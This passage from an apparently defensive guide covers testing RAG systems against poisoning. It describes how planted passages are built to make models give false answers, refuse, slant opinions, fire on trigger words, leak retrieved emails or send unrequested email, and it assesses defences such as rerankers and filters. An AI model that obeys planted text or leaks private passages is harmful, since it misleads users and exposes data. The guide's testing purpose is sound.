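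The threat to medical systems is less certain than it appears from these rates. Xian and colleagues assume that an attacker could add text to PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, because it is publicly accessible, but public access doesn't include permission to add text. The retrieval result matters for a medical system only if an outsider can add text to the database it searches.

Some operators have the system rephrase each question before searching, hoping that the new wording won't match planted text. Chang and colleagues found that this lowered retrieval of the planted text by less than 10 percentage points on most corpora, and that an attacker who optimized for several phrasings at once recovered the loss. Agents also rephrase questions when they choose their own search terms. In one of the email tests, a passage that copied the user's question reached the top five in only 56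 percent of GPT-4o's runs, while the optimized prefix reached it in every run. Testers should therefore record both what the user typed and the search terms the retriever receives.

### Rerankers, and attacks written for them

The experiments so far used a retriever alone, but many deployed systems add a reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured the effect of adding one on Natural Questions, with Llama3-8B as the answering model. The retriever picked 100 candidates, and a small reranker called MiniLM chose the final five. They had fine-tuned the reranker only on clean questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with five planted passages per question.

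| Attack | Retriever only | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2 | 2.4 |
| CorruptRAG-AS, which presents the right answer as outdated | 85.8 | 3.0 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 72.6 | 34.8 |
| False text alone | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Adapted attack, reranker unknown | 91.8 | 63.0 |
| Adapted attack, reranker known | 82.2 | 72.2 |

Because a reranker processes the question and passage together, it can give a low score to a passage in which a copied question doesn't fit the rest. Yang and colleagues also added a normalization step that appends the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted passage gets no advantage from containing it. The figures include this step, so operators who install a reranker without it may not see the same drop.

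The reranker was least effective against the false text alone, whose success rate fell by only about a quarter. A reranker scores text by its relevance to the question, and a well-written false answer is relevant.

The basic version of the adapted attack needs no access to the system. A language model writes false text in the direct, confident, question-focused style that rerankers score highly. The stronger version also changes about 1 percent of the characters, guided by the reranker's scores. With one planted passage per question instead of five, the stronger version still succeeded 58.6 percent of the time. Success rates were lower on MS MARCO, at 40.6 percent for the basic version and 53.0 percent for the stronger one, so the reranker remained somewhat useful there.

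The number of candidates also affects the attack's success. When the retriever passed 40 candidates to the reranker instead of 100, the basic version's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 63.0 to 76.4 percent. A longer list gives the reranker more passages that weren't planted to choose from, but slows the answer.

Splitting documents into passages can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG with six language models and three sets of questions. It succeeded on 84 to 93 percent of questions when the system used a retriever alone, but on 12 to 17 percent when the system also split documents and reranked the pieces. To find out why, they compared each document's similarity to the question with that of its most similar piece. With pieces of 128 characters, that piece had about 32 percent of the whole document's similarity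 for a typical PoisonedRAG document. The figure was 81 percent for text written so that every piece could stand alone. An attack that combined such text with optimization for a reranker succeeded on 89 to 96 percent of questions.

These success rates need some caution because in several of Nie and colleagues' tests, the shares of correct answers and successful attacks add up to more than 100 percent, so some answers must count as both. An answer that mentions the false claim alongside the right one is less harmful than one that gives only the false claim.

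Pieces of 128 characters are also very short. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used pieces of 512 or 768 tokens, and switching between these sizes made little difference. Pieces that long can probably hold a planted paragraph without splitting it.

### Keyword search under attack

Text optimized against embeddings may contain few of the words in the question, in which case a keyword search would rank it low. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack needed both of its planted documents to rank in the top five. They did so in 19 of 50 attempts with embedding search alone, and in none when embeddings were combined with BM25, the keyword formula described earlier.

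The protection disappeared when Thornton optimized the documents for embeddings and keywords together. Both documents then reached the top five in all 25 attempts. The paper reports a lower success rate, 20 to 44 percent, because it counts an attack as successful only if the documents also stay out of the results for most harmless questions. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would care about that, but a customer who asks the targeted question gets the planted text either way. The second test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, which may have made the attack easier.

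Two further studies seem to disagree about whether BM25 or embedding retrievers are more exposed to planted text. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite correct passages to include false claims while keeping their keywords. The attack succeeded on at most 1.1 percent of questions with BM25 as the retriever. With an embedding retriever trained to resist such passages, it still succeeded on 7.2 percent when a tenth of the data was poisoned. Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations and found that BM25 was the most exposed of three retrievers, with an embedding retriever returning planted text about 4 percentage points less often than BM25.

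Much of this is due to how the planted texts were written. Pereira and colleagues' passages opened with the question and repeated its main terms, which raises a passage's BM25 score. Kumar and colleagues did not optimize their passages for any retriever, so their result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Neither kind of search is safer in general, because an attacker can write for whichever one the system uses. Combining them at least forces the attacker to write text that ranks well in both.

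### Where laboratory conditions differ from deployment

Most of these experiments give the attacker advantages that an outsider may lack. The attacker knows the target question, can add one to five passages for it, and often faces a system without a reranker. The questions usually have one short correct answer, which makes success easy to count but leaves out requests for advice or summaries. Nobody moderates the corpus, removes duplicates, or checks for pages that open with a string of odd words.

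Attacks built for one system may also fail on another. Thornton tried three attacks on a collection of 156,777 documents from a maker of network security products. Planted documents optimized for general security texts and a different embedding model never appeared in the results. When he used the target's own embedding model, the planted document ranked first or second in all three cases. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how an operator who tests with a ready-made set of attack texts could wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

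Other laboratory conditions make the attacker's task harder than it is in practice. In the experiments, newly added passages must outrank the legitimate ones. On the web, an attacker can avoid this problem by commenting on a page that search engines already rank highly, as Zhang and colleagues simulated with Reddit. Deployed corpora also change, unlike laboratory ones, so a planted passage that ranks sixth today may enter the top five when someone deletes an old manual that ranked above it.

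Settings that operators choose for other reasons also affect these attacks. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a planted one by about 9 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered attack success by about 4 points, presumably because clean passages filled more of the retrieved slots.

### A test on the operator's own system

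The test should run on a private copy of the system, because planted text in the live index could reach real users. The copy needs the same documents, splitting rules, embedding model, keyword search, reranker and k, along with any limits on which documents a user can search. Web search is harder to isolate, but the tester can add text to saved search results, as Zhang and colleagues did, and separately measure how often the search returns a page that outsiders can edit.

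The questions should come from the system's logs, with personal details removed, and should include rare subjects as well as common ones. The tester divides them into two groups, writes the planted text using only the first, and measures retrieval on the second. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses this design and counts the held-out questions for which at least one planted document is in the top 20 results. The two groups should cover the same subjects in different words, to match an attacker who can guess what customers ask but not how they word it. A second run, with the planted text written from the same questions used to measure retrieval, gives the worst case.

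Testers should plant text only through routes that an attacker could use. If customers can post one review per product, a test with five reviews of the same product from one account overstates the risk. The attacks should become more skilled in steps, starting with an unrelated instruction and a plausible false text, then adding a copy of the question, and finally using text adapted to the particular retriever and reranker. Without that last step, Yang and colleagues' reranker would have looked much stronger than it was.

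The tester records the rank of the planted text after each stage, since the chance of reaching the model is a product:

P(in final top-k) = P(among candidates) × P(in final top-k | among candidates)

Suppose the shop tests whether planted product reviews get retrieved. Its system combines embeddings with BM25, passes 100 candidates to a reranker, and gives the model the best five. The tester plants one review at a time and tries 100 held-out questions about which laptop to buy. These results are invented.

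| Planted review | Questions with the review among the candidates | Questions with the review in the final five |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instruction | 2 | 0 |
| Plausible false review | 71 | 22 |
| Copied question and false review | 97 | 9 |
| Review adapted to the whole system | 94 | 58 |

The review with the copied question almost always passes the first stage, but the reranker then removes it for 88 of 97 questions. The plausible review takes no technical skill to write and reaches the model more than twice as often. The reranker lets the adapted review through for 58 of 94 questions, so the shop can't rely on reranking to stop a skilled attacker.

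With 100 questions, a result of 58 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 48 to 67 percent, and the zero in the first row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the embedding model, the reranker or k, and after any large change to the documents.

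## Testing what planted text makes the model do

The shop's adapted review reached the model for 58 of 100 questions, but the tester doesn't yet know what it did to the answers. That depends on a second probability:

P(effect) = P(in final top-k) × P(effect | in final top-k)

The tester can measure the second factor separately by pasting the planted passage into the prompt, next to the honest passages that the retriever normally returns. Without the honest passages, the test would overstate the danger, because the model would have no other passages to draw on. The tester should repeat this for each of the effects below.

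### A false answer from a single passage

PoisonedRAG added five passages per question, usually enough to outnumber the genuine ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer. When they allowed the attacker only one passage, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 52 percent of the questions with GPT-4o.

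Their own attack, CorruptRAG, discredits the genuine passages. The planted text opens with a copy of the question so that the retriever selects it. It then presents the right answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. In the laptop example, it would describe 30 days as the old return period and 7 days as the new one. The model still receives the genuine passage, but the planted text provides a reason to discount it. The attacker must know the right answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose so that it also affects answers to related questions.

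CorruptRAG plants text that makes a claim about which source is newer but gives the model no instructions. It succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions across three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. A planted instruction to give the false answer succeeded on 64 to 95 percent. On Natural Questions, adding a warning to the prompt against following instructions in the passages lowered the success of the planted instruction from 78 to 63 percent, but both versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded on more than 90 percent of questions.

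Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to models' reliance on recent information. The attack kept working when they deleted the words "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" one at a time, so a filter that looks for one of these words would miss the version without it. The test doesn't separate the effect of recency from the effect of being told that other sources are wrong.

### When a passage overrides what the model knows

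In *ClashEval*, an early measurement of this conflict, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and altered the answer in a relevant passage by a little or a lot. Six models, including GPT-4o, gave up their own right answer for the passage's false one more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own first answer.

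A simple calculation shows how confidence and the number of passages might interact. Suppose that each passage multiplies the odds in favour of its own answer by 4:

odds of the right answer = prior odds × 4^(honest passages − planted passages)

Suppose each planted passage multiplies the odds against a true fact by 4. A model that is 90 percent sure of the fact starts with odds of 9 to 1. One planted passage lowers the odds to 9 to 4, or 69 percent, and a second lowers them to 9 to 16, or 36 percent. If the model knows nothing about the subject, the odds start at 1 to 1, and one planted passage lowers them to 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The weight of 4 is invented and models don't literally calculate this way, but the example explains why private facts, such as the shop's return policy, are easier to falsify than well-known ones. CorruptRAG in effect reduces the weight of the honest passages,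 so adding more of them helps less.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added more honest passages to standard question sets to test their effect. The table gives percentages for Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. "Places" is the share of those five that were planted.

| Attack | Original: places | Original: success | Medium expansion: places | Medium expansion: success | Large expansion: places | Large expansion: success |
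|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 96 | 62 | 48 | 11 | 19 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 95 | 88 | 40 | 50 | 17 | 20 |
| Planted instruction | 91 | 94 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Most of the drop happened at retrieval, where the added passages pushed planted ones out of the top five. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG filled a similar share of those places, but CorruptRAG succeeded more than four times as often, so the model's response to the planted text also affected the results.

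Few real document stores repeat a fact as often as these expanded sets do. Retrieving more passages from the original set is no substitute for that repetition, because the extra passages seldom contained the right answer and most attacks worked just as well.

The operator's prompt also affects the model's answers, so a tester should use the deployed prompt. Zhang, Xin and colleagues told the model to answer from the supplied passages and to keep the answer as short as possible, which discourages a model from using its own knowledge or mentioning that sources disagree. A tester should also vary the signs of authority in the planted text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attack called AuthChain that combines such signs with a self-contained chain of evidence.

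Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared ten models, all from early 2025 or before. All were substantially vulnerable, though Claude resisted false answers markedly better than the others. Newer models know more, which should help them resist false claims about well-known facts but not about private ones. In an experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories about users.

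### Refusal to answer

An attacker may only want the system not to answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this attack jamming, and they call the planted text a blocker document. A refusal is hard to check against the facts, and people are used to seeing models decline to answer.

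Shafran and colleagues made blockers in three ways: with an instruction to refuse, with text written by another language model to suggest that the information isn't available, and with an automatic search. The search starts with a copy of the question followed by 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, it tries 32 replacements for one token, runs the question through the system with each one, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a refusal.

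One blocker made by this search, retrieved alongside four genuine passages, stopped 28 to 73 percent of the answers that six small open models had given without it. In a trial with only ten questions per model, blockers built directly against larger models stopped three answers from GPT-4o-mini, one from GPT-4o and three from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the system, with an edited document in place each time, which an operator might notice. Building the blocker on another system avoids this risk but works less well, since blockers made for one small model stopped at most 19 percent of another's answers. Planted instructions need no search and stopped up to 90 percent of answers, but they work only if the model obeys them. Models with higher scores on existing safety tests were more vulnerable to jamming, possibly because they refuse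 more readily.

Refusals also occur without any attack, so a test needs to count refusals before any text is planted. In one set-up of the Phantom experiments described below, Gemma-7B refused 57 percent of questions about Spotify before the attack and 67 percent after it. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests of multi-turn conversations, the retriever returned practically no planted text for three attacks. Between 20 and 73 percent of answers still counted as successful refusals, so something other than the planted text must have caused them.

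### A slanted opinion

When a question has no single right answer, an attacker can try to shift the balance of the reply instead of falsifying a fact. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets the questions surrounding a disputed topic. For example, to influence opinion on whether AI stocks are in a bubble, the attacker plants text that the system will retrieve when people ask about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. A safeguard that covers only direct questions about the bubble would miss this attack.

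The attack first maps the subtopics, linking those that share search results or depend on each other in an argument. An agent then drafts a document for one cluster of subtopics, tests it on a stand-in model, and extends it to neighbouring clusters as long as the document keeps working. The attacker may plant ten documents per topic. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on 40 topics with an average of 146 questions each, and a separate model scored every answer as against, neutral or in favour.

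Between 12 and 33 percent of the answers moved in the attacker's direction, depending on the retriever, the answering model and the side the attacker took. A few percentage points of this are probably noise, because with one retriever, an older attack got its text into the results for fewer than 1 percent of questions, yet more than 4 percent of the answers still moved in the intended direction.

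The researchers also tested the effect on readers, with 81 students in three groups and two topics, Joe Biden and LeBron James. About 52 percent of the students who used the manipulated system moved towards the attacker's view, by an average of roughly 23 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions changed little in the group that used a clean system. Judging by the percentages, each group had 27 students, so the true share could plausibly be between 34 and 69 percent. An earlier study by the same research group, *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), also found shifts in opinion on vegetarianism and space colonization among 54 students.

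Gong and colleagues describe the attack as well hidden because few students in the third group, whose task was to look for manipulation, identified its target. For Biden, 22 percent did so, and for James, 7 percent. But another 52 and 41 percent, respectively, suspected a different target, so about three quarters suspected some manipulation on the Biden topic.

To test whether planted text slants a model's opinions, a tester should score the model's answers to many related questions with and without the text. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the slant appears only in the total score.

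### Behaviour that a single word sets off

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built planted passages that take effect only when the user's question contains a chosen word, such as a brand name. They optimize the opening of the passage p to minimize

(1/n) × Σ [sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ ⊕ t)], summed over n sample questions

Here qᵢ is a question without the trigger word t, and qᵢ ⊕ t is the same question with the word added. The first term pushes the passage away from ordinary questions, and the second pulls it towards questions that contain the trigger. The rest of the passage holds an instruction and, for models that don't follow it, a string of tokens optimized to make them follow it.

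Chaudhari and colleagues planted text meant to make a model give a hostile opinion when a question contained a trigger such as "amazon" or "xbox". Four small open models gave that opinion in 80 to 96 percent of cases, and never without the attack. The researchers used only 25 questions per trigger, repeated three times, and they knew the retriever. But the attack also worked on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product whose retriever they didn't know.

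Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how the retriever measures similarity. Their version of the Phantom attack, which aimed to make the model refuse to answer, succeeded on 97 percent of questions when the retriever used the dot product and on none when it used cosine similarity. The dot product tends to give higher scores to embeddings with large numbers, as it did for passage B in the first worked example, so an attacker can also optimize the size of those numbers. A tester can check a system's settings to see which measure it uses.

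Random testing is likely to miss a trigger. If a trigger word occurs in one question out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 questions will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The test set should include the names of the operator's products, competitors and well-known people, even if they are rare in the logs. The retriever can also carry a trigger. Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, in which an attacker trains a retriever to return planted text when the trigger appears. A clean document store doesn't rule this out, so the operator also needs to know where the retriever came from.

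### Disclosure of private passages

Retrieved passages often contain text that the model should use but not repeat in full. Chaudhari and colleagues loaded the Enron emails into Chat with RTX and planted one document with the trigger word "credit". When a question contained the word, the model printed all the retrieved text, including other people's emails.

In that test, the text appeared only on the screen of the person who owned the files. Repeating the text becomes a leak if the reader isn't allowed to see every passage, or if the output can leave the system, as it did through an image address in EchoLeak. A tester should record who receives the text as well as whether the model repeats it.

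A user can also extract passages without planting anything. Tran and colleagues describe questions with two parts: one resembles the wanted documents so that the retriever returns them, and the other tells the model to repeat what it was given. An attacker who doesn't know what the store contains can use random pieces of web text for the first part, then use whatever leaks to write the next question. Other attacks only try to find out whether a certain document is in the store, which can be sensitive if the store holds patient records, for example. Access rights can fail too. Microsoft Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted, which the survey attributes to a component with more access than the user.

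### An unwanted action

If the model can use tools, planted text can also make it take actions. Chaudhari and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B access to an email function. In 64 percent of cases, a planted document made it send an email that nobody had requested. Without optimized tokens, the plain instruction worked in 55 percent of cases. The SSH-key experiment described earlier showed how much the surrounding software can change such a rate.

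Zhang, Xin and colleagues adapted several attacks to agents that retrieve solved examples from memory. AgentPoison succeeded in 83 percent of cases with GPT-4o but only 4 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An adapted version of CorruptRAG succeeded more often with Claude (66 percent) than with GPT-4o (51 percent), so testing with AgentPoison alone would have made Claude look nearly immune.

### How much a low injection rate protects

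Current models follow planted instructions far less often than those in most of these experiments, but an attacker can plant many texts, and many users may retrieve the same one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
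| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At a success rate of 1 percent per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The figure given earlier for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0 percent with 15 attempts. If that is the share of cases in which any of the attempts worked, the rate per attempt is about 0.13 percent, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 13 percent of the time.

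Real attempts are not independent. The formula overstates the risk if the model fails only on one unusual kind of text, because repeating other kinds achieves nothing. It understates the risk if the attacker learns from each failure. Testers should report the rate per attempt and per scenario, and whether the attacker could see earlier results.

### Attacks on more complex systems

Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a false answer, three a refusal, and three a refusal when a trigger appears. The researchers wrote the planted texts for a basic system, then tried them on six more complex designs. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for four of these, in percent.

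| Attack | Basic system | IRCoT | SuRe | RQ-RAG | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 62 | 60 | 48 | 70 | 11 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 12 |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 94 | 94 | 67 | 71 | 4 |
| Jamming by instruction | 85 | 85 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Jamming by automatic search | 59 | 62 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| AgentPoison, adapted to cause refusals | 99 | 100 | 26 | 6 | 1 |

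IRCoT, which alternates between searching and reasoning, gave no protection. SuRe summarizes the passages separately for each candidate answer and compares the results, which made every attack in the table less successful but left false answers common. RQ-RAG, which rewrites and splits up questions before searching, stopped nearly all the refusals but not the false answers, perhaps because a system that searches several times can replace an empty answer but nothing prompts it to replace one that looks complete.

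FLARE held all 13 attacks to a success rate of 12 percent or less because it searches only when the model seems to need it. Searching less also lowers accuracy when the store is good. On the large expansion, where PoisonedRAG mostly failed, FLARE answered 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for the basic system.

Multi-turn conversations also weakened many of the attacks. The system rewrote each question using the earlier turns, so the planted copy of the question matched the rewritten one less closely. With GPT-4o-mini, the planted instruction's success rate fell from 94 to 17 percent, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 62 to 44 percent.

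InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model handles the passages, also prevented refusals better than false answers. They cut jamming to 8 percent or less on Natural Questions, but the rewritten CorruptRAG still succeeded on 62 and 69 percent of questions. Two filters, one for improbable wording and one for unusually long embeddings, had almost no effect on either attack.

TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to the answering step, kept false answers to 3 to 6 percent. But on the large expansion, its filter also removed 91 to 100 percent of the clean passages. A system that discards nearly everything it retrieves works almost like closed-book answering, and the attack success rate doesn't measure this.

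### What to record

A single success rate does not show most of these differences, so the tester should run every question with and without the planted text and log four things each time.

- **Retrieval:** whether the planted passage reached the model, at what rank, and how many honest passages came with it.
- **Answer:** whether it contains the right claim, the attacker's claim, both or neither. In the multi-turn tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer demanded by a planted instruction only 2 percent of the time, but gave the right answer only 15 percent of the time.
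- **Citation:** which passages the answer cites, and whether they support it.
- **Action:** every tool call with its contents, including calls that another safeguard blocked, and every link or image in the output.

Suppose the shop's adapted review falsely says that a competing laptop's battery has been recalled. The tester asks the same 100 questions before and after planting the review in the private copy. These results are invented.

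| Result | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Review among the final five passages | 0 | 58 |
| Answer repeats the recall as fact | 0 | 33 |
| Answer mentions the recall but doubts it | 0 | 9 |
| No recommendation | 4 | 10 |
| Answer cites the review | 0 | 21 |
| Assistant takes an action nobody requested | 0 | 1 |

The attack succeeded on 33 percent of all questions, and on 57 percent of those where the model received the review. At least 12 of the 33 false answers didn't cite the review, so a customer couldn't have traced the claim to it. The rise in missing recommendations from 4 to 10 could be chance, so the tester should repeat those questions several times before blaming the review.

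The tester should investigate the single action first, even though its count is the smallest in the table. The full log of that run will show what the assistant tried to do, and repeating the question will help estimate how often it happens. A search for another product can probably wait, but if the assistant tried to look up another customer's order, the shop should remove the order-lookup tool from product questions before running more tests.

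## Choosing defences that keep retrieval on, and checking that they work

The adapted review led the assistant to answer 33 of 100 questions falsely and to take one action that nobody requested. The shop could prevent both by removing reviews from the search, but customers would lose the information in honest reviews. To keep retrieval on, the shop can control what enters the corpus, filter passages after retrieval, change how the model combines them, or limit what the assistant does after reading text from outsiders. Researchers have worked mostly on filters, and many of their published results look better than they should because of how the researchers wrote the planted text.

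### Controlling what enters the corpus

Provenance is a record of who wrote a passage and how it arrived. With that record, the shop's software can search only the policy manual when a customer asks about returns. A planted review then can't reach the model, however closely it matches the question. Many systems already check who may read a passage. Slack AI did, but the attack on it still succeeded because no rule depended on who had written the message.

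The record has to come from the software that stores the passage, because an attacker chooses every word of a planted text, including any author's name or date. For this reason, the filter in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) uses no such self-declared details. When software splits a document, every piece must keep the document's label. When the assistant saves a note, the note needs the label of the least trusted text the assistant had read before writing it. Otherwise, text from a customer's email can end up labelled as an internal record.

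Restricting sources reduces coverage. The manual won't help a customer with an unusual driver problem, but a web forum might. Knowing where a document came from also doesn't establish that it's true, since one of the four editors may upload a supplier's false PDF in good faith.

A softer approach gives each source a trust score. For a company's own document store, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) suggests basing the score on how often staff open a document, how senior its author is and when it was last updated. The date is a risky signal, because the CorruptRAG attack works by presenting planted text as the latest information. Kumar and Sahaym tested trust scores but don't count the results as evidence that the scores can detect planted text, because in their data a passage's source revealed exactly whether it was planted, which wouldn't be true of reviewers on a shop's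 website.

### Filters that score each passage separately

A filter gives each retrieved passage a suspicion score and removes the passages that score above a threshold. One common score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's wording is according to a language model. For a passage of n words, the calculation is

f = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it)

Strictly, perplexity is e to the power f, but both rank passages in the same order. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, f is 2.3, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 6.9. Strings of random-looking characters score high, but fluent false text doesn't. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity threshold missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions.

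A passage that joins a copied question to a false text may still differ between its first and second halves. The filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each passage in two and computes f for each half. It removes a passage if the two scores differ by an unusual amount, if either half scores unusually high, or if the whole passage is unusually similar to the question. The system retrieves extra passages so that enough remain after filtering.

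The filter treats a score as unusual if it falls in the most extreme 2.5 percent of a sample from the store. The difference between halves can be unusually high or low, so the tests together can remove up to 10 percent of clean passages; Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8 percent. Cheng and colleagues describe a random sample, but a retriever picks the texts most similar to the question, so nearly everything it returns would exceed a similarity limit based on random texts. Kumar and Sahaym set the limits from clean retrieved passages instead.

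Cheng and colleagues named their filter RAGuard, which is also the name of a fact-checking dataset and of Kumar and colleagues' system, whose retriever training was discussed earlier. From here on, RAGuard means the filter.

The system by Kumar and colleagues also includes a filter that generates one answer from all k passages and then k more, leaving out a different passage each time. It removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer's meaning and reduces the model's uncertainty. With five passages, the model writes six answers before the final one. No attack succeeded against this filter in the completed tests on Natural Questions, but those attacks used rewritten versions of correct passages rather than PoisonedRAG. Several planted passages with the same claim would probably make the filter less effective, because removing one leaves the others in place.

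*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes FilterRAG, which removes passages crowded with words from the question and its answer. A small model answers the question from each passage alone. FilterRAG then counts the passage's words that resemble the question or that answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. It removes passages that score above a threshold, which must be low enough to catch planted text but high enough to keep clean text. The clean passages it is most likely to remove are short, direct answers, which a help desk needs.

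Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, check the answer instead of the passages. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, recorded just before the model gave right or poisoned answers. The classifier caught about 98 percent of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of right ones. To use this method, an operator needs examples of attacks for training and access to the model's internals, which commercial models usually don't offer.

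### Filters that compare passages with each other

Attackers often plant several passages with the same false claim, and these passages tend to resemble one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a tight cluster if its members also share much of their wording. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

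The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded against a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model with one planted passage per question, in percent.

| Question set | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68 | 54 | 13 |
| Natural Questions | 51 | 40 | 11 |
| MS MARCO | 43 | 44 | 12 |

A single planted passage has no similar passages to cluster with, so most of the protection came from the knowledge check. That check depends on the model's internal knowledge. On Natural Questions, the model answered 70 percent of questions correctly without retrieval and 69 percent with it, but it has no knowledge of the shop's return policy to compare with the passages.

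GuardRAG, by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-copies, which it defines as pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. It groups the rest by distance, using a limit that adapts to each question, and scores every group of three or more:

suspicion = similarity to the question × log(group size + 1) × compactness

A group's compactness is the inverse of its members' average distance from its centre. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. With GPT-4o and five planted passages, attacks succeeded on 0 to 8 percent of questions, compared with 23 to 40 percent without a defence.

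But honest passages also form groups. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean store, the filter removed 35.6 percent of the clean passages instead of 11.4 percent, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent. Suppose the shop's manual, help page and delivery email all give 30 days in different words, and one planted review says 7. GuardRAG may remove the three honest passages and keep the review, because a single passage can't form a group of three. An attacker who knew the defence and spread out the planted passages still succeeded on 23 percent of questions.

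Shen and colleagues look for contradictions instead of resemblance:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
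4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

If passages 1, 2 and 4 say 30 days while 3 and 5 say 7 days, the system keeps 1, 2 and 4. With ten passages, it checks at most 1,024 sets, which takes milliseconds. Generating the separate answers takes longer, and the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with a small Mistral model.

When nobody attacked, the defence lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions only slightly, from 66.6 percent to 66.0. When the top-ranked passage contained an injected instruction, accuracy was 59.6 percent with the defence and 31.2 percent without it. Shen and colleagues also tried an attack that made the model answer "A or B", where A was right and B was false, because the contradiction checker rarely flags such an answer as conflicting with A. More planted passages got through, but accuracy didn't fall, since the model usually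 chose A in the end.

The method fails when planted passages form the largest consistent set. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, attack success against it rose from 16 to 46 percent when the attacker planted five passages instead of three. Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense on the web, where search companies have spent decades making rankings hard to manipulate. In a private store, rank often reflects only similarity to the question, which an attacker can raise.

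### Answering from each passage and voting

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limits each passage to one vote. The model answers from every passage separately, or says that the passage doesn't help, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the system retrieves k passages, of which m are planted. Let a be the number of clean passages that support the right answer and b the number that happen to support the attacker's answer. The right answer wins only if

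a > m + b

Clean passages that don't answer the question add nothing to either side. The table applies the rule to ten retrieved passages.

| Planted (m) | Clean, right answer (a) | Clean, false answer (b) | Clean, no answer | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 to 2 | Right answer wins |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 4 | Right answer wins |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 to 5 | Tie |
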